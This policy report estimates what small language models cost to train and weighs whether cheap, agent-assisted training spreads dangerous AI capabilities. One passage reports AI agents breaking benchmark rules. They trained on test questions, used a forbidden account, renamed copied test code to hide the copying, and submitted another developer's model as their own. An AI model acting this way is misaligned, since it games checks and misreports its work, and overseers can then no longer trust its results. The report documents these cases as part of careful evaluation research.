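# How much cheaper training of modest language models adds to the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

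## What is being judged, and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Developing one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. A weak model can cost less than $100. Some abilities of AI models are dangerous, so governments and researchers watch capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the few who had it first to many others. Policy analysts, release committees and researchers with code to publish have to judge how much, if at all, cheap training of modest models speeds up that diffusion.

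Suppose a university team has written an automated recipe that trains a one-billion-parameter chatbot for a few hundred dollars. The user rents the hardware and starts a script, and an AI coding agent does much of the tuning that an engineer would otherwise do. The team wants to put the code online, but a colleague objects that it will help dangerous abilities reach more people, faster. Is the colleague right?

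Closely related recipes are already public. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who is now an independent researcher, released a project called nanochat. Its first version used about 8,000 lines of code to train a chatbot with 561 million parameters in four hours, for about $100 (Willison, 2025). GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By March 2026, training a model to match it cost about $48, according to nanochat's project page (Karpathy, 2025). Karpathy compares talking to the resulting model to talking to a kindergartener. When Willison asked a copy of the model to tell him about dogs, it claimed to be a veterinary doctor who had worked with over 1,000 of them.

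The automated part exists too. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported that Karpathy let an AI agent work for two days on about 630 lines of training code for a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes sped up the training of a larger but still small model by 11%.

### How a model comes about

A language model contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected units. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. "Parameters" covers all the numbers that training adjusts, but in practice people use the two words interchangeably. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy the model, run it and train it further without asking its developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can release the weights of a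 closed model at any time, but once people have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model tries to predict a huge quantity of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts badly. Pretraining the first version of nanochat took about 24 gigabytes of text and eight rented chips, while pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a good deal about language and the world but mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

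Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Post-training for nanochat's first version used 568,000 examples of conversations, exam questions and school mathematics, and then another 21,400. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of harmful training examples can undo this training in an open-weight model.

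Two shortcuts, fine-tuning and distillation, matter for any argument about cost. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data, so whoever does it doesn't pay for pretraining. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Some researchers have distilled strong models with as few as 1,000 examples from a teacher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it can speed up the spread of advanced abilities, including those of closed models.

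Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Karpathy puts the nanochat run at 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) identifies GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, at least 250,000 times as much as nanochat. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, because better data and algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

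### What counts as a dangerous capability

In policy debates, "dangerous AI capabilities" means something narrower than anything harmful a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for abilities that could lead to severe physical harm or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale. Most of the discussion is about three kinds.

- **Help with cyberattacks.** A model finds weaknesses in software or writes code that exploits them. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software.
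- **Help with biological or chemical weapons.** The worry is mainly about novices, whom a model could guide through work that otherwise takes expert training. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out.
- **Acting outside human control.** A system deceives its operators or evades their attempts to stop it. The experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet do this on a scale that would threaten a lasting loss of control, but that they were improving in relevant skills.

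Anderljung and colleagues also list producing highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation as a dangerous capability. Ordinary fraud, fake images and spam fall below their threshold, though they do real damage and can be done with a much less capable model.

Specialised biological models are an exception to judging risk by size. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, and that similar biological design tools could help a weapons maker. That is about two and a half times the compute of a nanochat run. A general chatbot trained with the same compute has nothing like AlphaFold's skill with proteins, so the comparison does not make the team's recipe more worrying. But a specialised biological model needs its own assessment, because a low training cost does not show that it is safe.

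### Three classes of modest model

A sub-frontier model is any model clearly less capable than the frontier models of the same date. The term covers almost every model that exists, but the answer to this report's question depends on differences among those models, so we need separate names for three classes of them.

| Class | Ability and size | How someone gets one | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby-scale model | Roughly GPT-2 ability, up to about a billion parameters | Trains it from scratch for under about $1,000 | nanochat |
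| Mid-size model | Several billion parameters | Trains it from scratch for up to a few million dollars, or adapts downloaded weights for far less | Alpaca |
| Near-frontier open-weight model | Trails the best closed models by months | Downloads it | GLM-5.3 |

The team's chatbot is at the upper end of the hobby-scale class. Alpaca was a chatbot that Stanford researchers made in March 2023. GLM-5.3 is a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, which published the full weights only after outside partners had tested it. The months in the last row are how far advanced open-weight models lag the closed frontier, which tends to be "only several" months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Downloading such a model costs nothing, but running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial hardware and skill.

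Arguments about "small models" often start in one of these classes and finish in another. Alpaca is an early case. The Stanford group took LLaMA, a model that Meta had trained, and fine-tuned it on sample answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues use it as an example of rapid proliferation and give the cost as less than $600. That sum fits the budget of a hobbyist, but it paid for the fine-tuning alone. Meta had paid for the pretraining, and OpenAI for the teacher. Someone who hears "a ChatGPT imitation for $600" and concludes that $600 of training from scratch buys a comparable model has moved from the mid-size class to the hobby-scale class without noticing. (The group later took the model offline over cost and safety concerns. The code stayed public.)

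In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at RAND, counts any model with fewer than 30 billion parameters as "low-compute". The upper end of that range is more than fifty times the size of the first nanochat model. Using data on over 5,000 open models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, he finds that the model size needed to reach a fixed average score on a set of standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. By his estimate, consumer machines would be enough for an attacker to run nearly all of the campaigns he considers, which include disinformation botnets, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion.

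This is useful evidence about running models that somebody else has trained, but it has little bearing on people who train one from scratch, and the harms are mostly ordinary crimes. For part of his case, Puri cites experiments in which Claude 3.5, a closed model, wrote fraudulent emails as persuasive as those of human experts. He extends the result to small models because several open ones with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking of chatbots. That ranking measures which answers people prefer in conversation, so he is assuming that the small models are equally skilled at fraud. Puri grants that nobody has fully proven that models of this size can carry out the campaigns.

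People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who chats with nanochat and finds it childish may conclude that fears about open models are silly, even though most of those fears concern models that cost thousands of times more to build.

### The chain that the worry needs

The colleague's objection is really five claims in a row. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The cost of a given ability falls.** It has fallen before, and steeply. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They call this the access effect: as training becomes more efficient, a fixed ability costs less. Working out the full price of the team's model tests the claim for today, and projecting the trend tests it for later years.

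2. **More people build models as a result.** A low bill for hardware helps only those who also know what to do with the hardware. Here the automation of the recipe counts for more than its price, and the test is to measure how much of the work AI tools really take over.

3. **Some of the models have a dangerous ability.** Only tests of the model in the dangerous fields can show this, and a reassuring result has a date on it. Alongside the access effect, Pilz and colleagues describe a performance effect: a fixed budget buys more ability as time passes. In their account a new ability appears first at the companies that spend most on compute, later at firms with moderate budgets, and at last among individuals. By then the big spenders have moved on to something stronger.

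4. **Some of the builders mean harm.** No experiment on a model can establish this. The assessor has to name the people in question and say what they can do. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's, and they warn that these groups interact: a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for ordinary users to download. The person who does harm therefore need not be the person who trained anything. For loss of control the link is looser still, since a careless builder would be enough.

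5. **The model gives them something they could not otherwise get.** Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over the best alternative that person has, and marginal risk is the risk a model or tool adds to what already exists. Two pieces of evidence bear on this link: a comparison with search engines, experts and existing models, and a measurement of the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and a downloadable model matching it.

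The simplest version of the story has a problem at the fifth link. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves, so every drop in training cost widens access. They then relax this assumption, because when a large developer releases its model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it. Anyone who can run the team's recipe can also download a model that cost millions to train.

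The five claims work roughly like factors in a multiplication. Ten times as many builders add no danger if none of their models has the dangerous ability, and a capable model adds little if people could already download the same help for free. The colleague therefore has to defend all five claims, while the team needs to refute only one, provided the refutation holds for the class of model that the recipe produces and for as long as the recipe is likely to stay in use. If all five claims hold, the assessor still has to compare the added danger with the danger that frontier development adds over the same period. That comparison bears on which models should fall under release rules and laws.

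Researchers who work on modest models disagree about how much risk these models add. Puri argues that advanced abilities are moving into small, easily run models so quickly that rules aimed at large amounts of compute leave serious gaps in security. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) takes the opposite view in its impact statement, arguing that the most powerful frontier models drive most of the risk and that work like this adds nothing meaningful to it, except possibly by spreading capabilities.

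## Working out what a modest language model costs to train

The price of a training run depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how much text it learns from. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, and this forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works back through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. Adding them gives the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

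> training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones in a long passage. It is also less accurate for very small models, where the table that converts tokens into numbers holds a large share of the parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that ignoring this table biases estimates for small models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of six but adds terms for the table and for relating tokens to one another. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the rule counts only those parameters. These details matter little for a rough estimate, such as whether a run costs $200 or $2 million.

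Getting from FLOP to money takes two more numbers: how fast the chips work and what they cost to rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

> cost = FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one GPU, the kind of chip that does the arithmetic, working for one hour. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, can do 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second at the number precision most developers train in. Real runs get less because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A convenient round figure is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak, at $3 per GPU-hour.

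### Two worked cases and a frontier model

Suppose the university team trains its one-billion-parameter chatbot on 20 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 10<sup>9</sup> and by 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> gives 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, one GPU would take 300,000 seconds, or 83 hours, and the run would cost $250. Eight GPUs would finish overnight at the same total cost.

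| | One billion parameters | Eight billion parameters | Grok 4 (outside estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 15 trillion | not public |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| GPU-hours | 83 | 500,000 | 246 million |
| Cost | $250 | $1.5 million | $490 million |

The 20 billion tokens come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which estimates the mix of model size and text that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. For small models, that is about 20 tokens per parameter. A second method in the same paper gives 27 billion tokens, which would raise the cost to about $340. Because a bigger model also needs more text, cost rises roughly with the square of model size. A ten-billion-parameter model trained this way takes 110 times the compute of the one-billion-parameter model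 and costs about $27,500.

The eight-billion-parameter model costs far more than that because it is trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the 2022 estimates, the optimal use of nearly the same compute would be to train a 67-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens. Developers train small models for longer than is optimal because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The run would take seven years on eight GPUs or three weeks on a thousand, so time is an obstacle as well as money. Somebody who can rent one server for a weekend can train the first model but not the second.

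Denain and Wu, pricing models from two Chinese companies, assume that training uses 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. Combining the ends of those ranges gives $145 to $675 for the small model and roughly $0.9 million to $4 million for the larger one, which indicates how far off the round figures could be. Small runs can use the chips more efficiently than the round figure assumes. Documentation for nanochat on Mintlify records a run of 4.33 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP that took 10,949 seconds on eight H100s, about half their peak speed.

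The rental price varies at least as much. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, writing for a company that rents out GPUs, gives a range of about $2 to $12 per hour and cites a market median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97 per H100 per hour, which would double both bills. Rents can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for the H100 as demand for AI services surged in 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median for the group of chips that includes the H100 rising from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. A cost estimate therefore needs to state its date and the chip used.

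For the frontier, the best public figure is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which the research group Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. By Epoch AI's estimate, it used about 700 times the compute of the eight-billion-parameter model and four million times that of the team's chatbot. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second and $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $1 billion. Epoch AI assumes a lower rental price, around $2, and more useful work from each chip. It also warns that its inputs rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. Estimates for other closed models can be even less precise, such as Epoch AI's range of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Uncertainty by a factor of two or even nine does not change the comparison with a $250 run, but it would matter to anyone applying a legal threshold.

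### The falling price of GPT-2

GPT-2 is the best-documented case of one ability getting cheaper. OpenAI trained it in 2019 and at first held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, puts the training at 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 an hour each, about $43,000 in all. (A guide to *nanochat* counts 256 TPUs, probably because each $8 unit had eight cores.)

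Karpathy judges whether a new model matches GPT-2 by its CORE score, an average over 22 tests that include school science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. Random guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1. The largest GPT-2 model, with about 1.6 billion parameters, scores 0.2565, and a model that beats this score is called "GPT-2 grade". The nanochat project keeps a leaderboard of the fastest times for training a GPT-2 grade model on eight H100s, which together rent for about $24 an hour.

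| Date | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 | about 12 hours | about $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

The October row is for the first release of *nanochat*, whose better-known $100 run fell short of GPT-2. The last row comes from RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project from June. The guide to nanochat gives the same time, with a CORE score of 0.2626. I calculated the cost as 1.65 hours at $24 an hour. Training would cost less on interruptible servers, which the owner can take back at short notice. *nanochat* puts the two-hour run at about $15 on one.

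One older figure often appears in the same series but doesn't belong there. In May 2024, Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Comparing this with the $73 run would wrongly suggest that GPT-2 became more expensive to train. The run is still a good check on the rule. It used 10 billion tokens, so the rule gives 7.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and a price of about $15 on H100s, close to what Karpathy paid on older chips.

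### Where the saving came from

Between 2019 and January 2026 the price fell by a factor of almost 600. Better hardware accounts for a factor of roughly six, measured by peak arithmetic per dollar. Google rated the $8 unit at about 420 trillion operations per second, while an H100 at $3 offers 989 trillion. Software, algorithms and data together account for the remaining factor of nearly 100. No published breakdown separates these three cleanly over the whole period, but the leaderboard includes examples of each.

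Software covers the code that keeps chips busy. In February 2026 Karpathy switched most of the arithmetic to fp8, a shorter number format that makes each training step slightly worse but much faster. Together with a small change in model size, this cut training time by 4.3%. Algorithms covers the design of the model and the way it learns. Doubling the amount of text the model processes before each weight update saved another 5.2%. For the next record, a contributor changed the data, replacing the training text with ClimbMix, a collection Nvidia had assembled. The time fell by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Two rounds of tuning by an AI agent then cut it to 1.65 hours.

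A similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, helps to show who did the underlying research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the contest's records from May 2024 to March 2026, when the winning time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. That is roughly the product of a factor of 6.7 from ideas that contestants imported from existing research, 3.0 from ideas they adapted, and 1.6 from ideas they invented. Most of the early progress came from catching up with methods that frontier research already used. Hobbyists therefore got much of the saving from research that other people had paid for and published, and later recipes will probably depend on that research too.

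### What a GPT-2 grade model can do

A model of this grade writes fluent sentences. After post-training, it can hold a simple conversation, attempt a short story or a poem, and answer some easy factual questions. It also often makes up facts, as the model that claimed to be a vet did. In its standard configuration, nanochat handles 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly three pages of English, which is too little to fit a long technical document or a large program.

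The CORE score is an incomplete measure of ability. Two models with the same average can differ widely on a particular task, and a developer who trains on educational text may gain more on exam-style questions than on anything else. Beating GPT-2 on CORE is also little evidence of skills that none of the 22 tests covers. Still, the score is so low that expert knowledge would be surprising unless somebody had trained the model for a narrow purpose.

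A larger budget pays for a larger model, but model size grows more slowly than the budget. At the round figures, $1,000 buys 4.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, enough for a compute-optimal model of about two billion parameters. Karpathy designed nanochat for budgets below $1,000.

### Adapting a model instead of training one

The same arithmetic gives the cost of fine-tuning. Suppose someone downloads an eight-billion-parameter model and trains it further on 50,000 examples of 400 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. This takes 9.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which is 40 minutes of GPU time and costs $2. If the chips run at only 15% of their peak, it still costs less than $6. Pretraining the same model cost about $1.5 million.

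With the budget held at about $100, somebody could train the downloaded model on another billion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, slightly more than nanochat's January run. The nanochat run yields a model of GPT-2 grade, while the downloaded model has already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the extra billion add the user's specialist material. Training from scratch is a poor choice for anyone who wants ability per dollar.

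The few dollars leave out some costs. Updating all eight billion weights takes more memory than a single H100 has, so people either rent several or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Memory is a much bigger problem with the largest open-weight models. One with 700 billion parameters fills about 700 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, and a server with eight H100s holds 640. Just holding the model therefore takes two such servers, which cost $48 an hour. Preparing good examples can also cost more than the computing.

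People may still train a model from scratch to study how training works, control exactly what is in the training data, or avoid depending on another developer's licence. These reasons matter little to someone who wants to misuse a model.

### Costs that the headline price leaves out

Published prices usually cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If the final run of the eight-billion-parameter model made up a similar share, its $1.5 million cost would imply total spending of $7 million to $16 million. Including experiments can also change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably used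 more in total.

Leaving out the cost of experiments understates what it took to develop a model, but it is nearly right for someone who follows a finished recipe, because the recipe's developers have already paid for the experiments. The AI agent's first round of tuning lasted two days, which would cost about $1,150 on an eight-GPU server at $24 an hour, and every later user gets the result for free. If the university team's code saves its users money, most of the saving will come from not having to repeat such work. Denain and Wu looked for a similar effect among companies that follow the frontier, which should need fewer experiments and so spend a higher share on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

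It is also easy to leave data and failed runs out of a budget. ClimbMix is free for nanochat users, but Nvidia had to build it, and a team that needs text nobody has published must collect and clean its own. Runs also crash or finish below the target. CORE scores are noisy enough that a run can miss GPT-2's score by chance, and the user then pays for a second run. The leaderboard times cover only pretraining and exclude evaluation, so evaluating the model and turning it into a chatbot cost extra. A beginner should probably budget for several times the record price, which is still a few hundred dollars for a hobby-scale model.

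The most harmful error in policy arguments is to treat the price of an old capability as the price of a current one. In 2019, the final training run of GPT-2, then one of the best language models in the world, cost $43,000. Matching it now costs about $40, roughly a thousand times less, but the final run of Grok 4, a more recent leading model, cost more than 11,000 times as much as GPT-2's. Only the fall in price applies to the team's recipe.

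## Checking how much AI tools reduce the work of training

AI tools can reduce the work of training in two ways. They can carry out a known recipe for someone who lacks the skill, by setting up the server, preparing the data, running the script and fixing whatever breaks. They can also find new improvements, such as a better rule for updating the weights. Help with known recipes lets more people train models, so it is relevant to the colleague's claim that cheap training will produce more builders. New improvements make training cheaper for everyone who gets the improved code, including people who could already train a model.

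Published speed-ups often mix improvements to experts' work with help for beginners. If an agent doubles the speed of an expert's code, that doesn't show that a beginner could have got the code running. An agent that can guide a beginner through a standard run may also never produce a new idea.

### Carrying out known work

As recently as 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao) reported that agents using leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements to a small training program, even with detailed hints.

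*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether agents could handle post-training from start to finish. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and search the web. Each agent received a base model, a benchmark (a standard test) and ten hours on one H100, and had to raise the model's score by training it. It got no starter code, data or settings. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering school and competition mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and medical conversations. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model, and a separate language model checked each run for violations. The computing for each run cost at most about $30.

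One run illustrates how much routine work an agent can take over. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It found a dataset online, wrote a training script and added a filter to keep test questions out of the data. The first training job timed out after almost six hours, having processed only 38% of its 203,000 examples. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again, but the trained model would not load because a configuration file was missing. The agent identified the file and downloaded it. With 48 minutes left, it trained the model once more, on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and the agent's fees came to $4.62. A beginner could easily have given up at the time-out or the missing file.

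The overall results are less impressive. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. (The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' post-training helps least.) The base models scored 7.5% without further training, largely because they gave answers in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training. Ten hours of work by the best agent therefore scored about five percentage points higher than a good prompt alone. Agents were improving fast, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had averaged only 9.9%.

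In three cases an agent beat the official version. The clearest was function calling, where a model must turn a request into a correctly formatted command for another program. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version. The agent only had to train this one skill, while Google needed a model that was good at many things. Someone with a harmful purpose may also want only one skill. But function calling depends heavily on format, and the base models started at 1.5%. On graduate-level science questions, where format helps less, almost all the agent-trained models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

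Rank and colleagues also caught agents breaking the rules. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so they should not account for the 89%, although the checking model can miss violations. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test itself, whose questions are in a file labelled as training data. In a different run, it used an OpenAI account to generate training data hours after noting that the rules forbade this. Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, and in one case it renamed functions copied from the test, which made the copying harder to see. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model after several failed attempts to train its own.

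An expert would probably notice some of these problems. A novice who asks an agent for a model that does well on a test might get one that has memorised the answers, and would have no easy way to tell. Using an agent therefore reduces the need for skill less than a successful run suggests, because somebody still has to check the result.

### What packaged know-how adds

The university team's recipe contains both code and decisions that experienced people have already made. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how much such decisions help an agent. They wrote down standard working practices for post-training and gave them to agents as a set of tools and rules. An agent had to use one fixed training program, do a small trial run before a big one, look at how the test presents its questions before preparing data, and log every round. The task was the one Rank and colleagues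 had devised, but run on a different Nvidia chip, the H20.

| Who or what prepared the base models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 12.1% |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the packaged practices | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with the packaged practices | 26.9% |
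| The models' developers | 51.1% |

The weaker agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained the most from the packaged practices. With them it scored 19.6%, about the same as GPT-5.4 scored without them in the same agent software (19.7%). GPT-5.4 gained 3.7 points in its own software, not far above the run-to-run spread of 2.4 points that Rank and colleagues had measured for that model.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the package, using one base model. An agent with the full package scored 32.6%, and an agent with none of it scored 26.7%. Removing only the rules for data reduced the score to 29.1%, and removing only the rules for training reduced it to 20.2%. Differences between runs may explain some of this, but the last result at least suggests that an incomplete package can be worse than none.

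This evidence suggests that a recipe can be harmful even though agents can already write training code, because written-down experience can partly make up for a weaker agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also an open model, so someone can run it without an account that a provider could close. But the best combination reached only about half the score of the official models, which anyone could download.

### Finding improvements that nobody had found

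In July 2026 METR proposed a way to compare how well agents and people do research. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets but falls behind on larger ones, because agents tend to pick up a few easy gains and then stall. The agent's budget covers both its fees and the chips for its experiments.

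METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as they can on eight H100s. METR first estimated how much human progress costs. In interviews, two prolific contestants estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together cut training time by 9.8%. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records, and used the interviews to correct the model's estimates. It arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

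In the same data, the cost of a gain differed widely between the two kinds of work. In the first 18 or so records, when contestants were mostly applying techniques from published research, a 1% gain cost only about $200.

METR then had six models try to improve on record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model had five days, a budget of up to $10,000, and 32 H100s for experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The progress claimed by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. By then, people had put an estimated $250,000 of labour into the contest.

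For a hobbyist these gains are tiny. A saving of 1.5% on nanochat's $48 run is worth 72 cents.

The maintainer of the speedrun reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of their ideas. The best idea came from GPT-5.5, which used timing logs to find a slow step in loading the text and rewrote it, gaining 0.4%. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less likely to help with other models. The maintainer rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the contest's target, including one that froze part of the network when the error was very close to that target.

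METR gives several caveats about these numbers. The weakest part is the estimate of what a 1% gain costs people. If it costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The results may understate what agents can do, because the set-up was wasteful, with 70% to 90% of most budgets spent on experiments, and because record 78 already included work by an earlier agent, which left fewer easy gains. The results could also overstate it if the companies trained their models on this contest. The method also doesn't measure people and agents working together, who might do much better than either alone.

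Another difficulty is that agents may remember published solutions. In earlier METR runs that started from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 said it was applying "known speedrun improvements" and added techniques from later records. METR excluded these runs from its results because recalling an answer is not research. But an agent's ability to recall published techniques is useful to a novice.

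Contest records show a similar pattern. METR sorted the speedrun's first 77 records in April 2026 and found four that credited an AI agent, each together with a human. None of the four contained a deep new idea. They included a faster way to run one calculation and better use of memory. One agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, an error that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and nobody has published how many attempts failed or how much guidance the humans gave.

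A dispute over a larger experiment shows how easily copying can be mistaken for discovery. The AI company Prime Intellect let agents from OpenAI and Anthropic work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents cut the count to 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. A critic, whose post appears on Trendshift, replied that nearly all of the gain came from human records and proposals that the agents had read online, and that none of the agents' own new ideas had worked.

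Prime Intellect then repeated the experiment without internet access, with 18 models and 153 runs, and reported the results in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Opus 4.8 39.4% and GPT-5.5 8.1%. Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Weaker models often dropped a good idea after one unlucky run or a bug of their own.

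These results suggest that METR's horizons are out of date, since the strongest model METR tested was Opus 4.8. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the agents were closing a gap that people had already closed. Fable 5's best run took about 1,670 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,000 at $3 an hour, before the agent's fees. As of August 2026, the best agents could rediscover much of what specialists knew about a tiny model, but it is still unclear whether they can go well beyond that.

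### Speeding up code that already works

Karpathy's agent, autoresearch, works on a similar problem. It changes the training code, trains a small model, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats. In the two-day run described earlier, about one experiment in 35 led to a change worth keeping. Two rounds of this tuning save about $9 each time somebody trains a GPT-2 grade model.

A thousand people who use the published code save almost $9,000 in total. They can do this without an agent, and they don't learn to do anything they couldn't do before.

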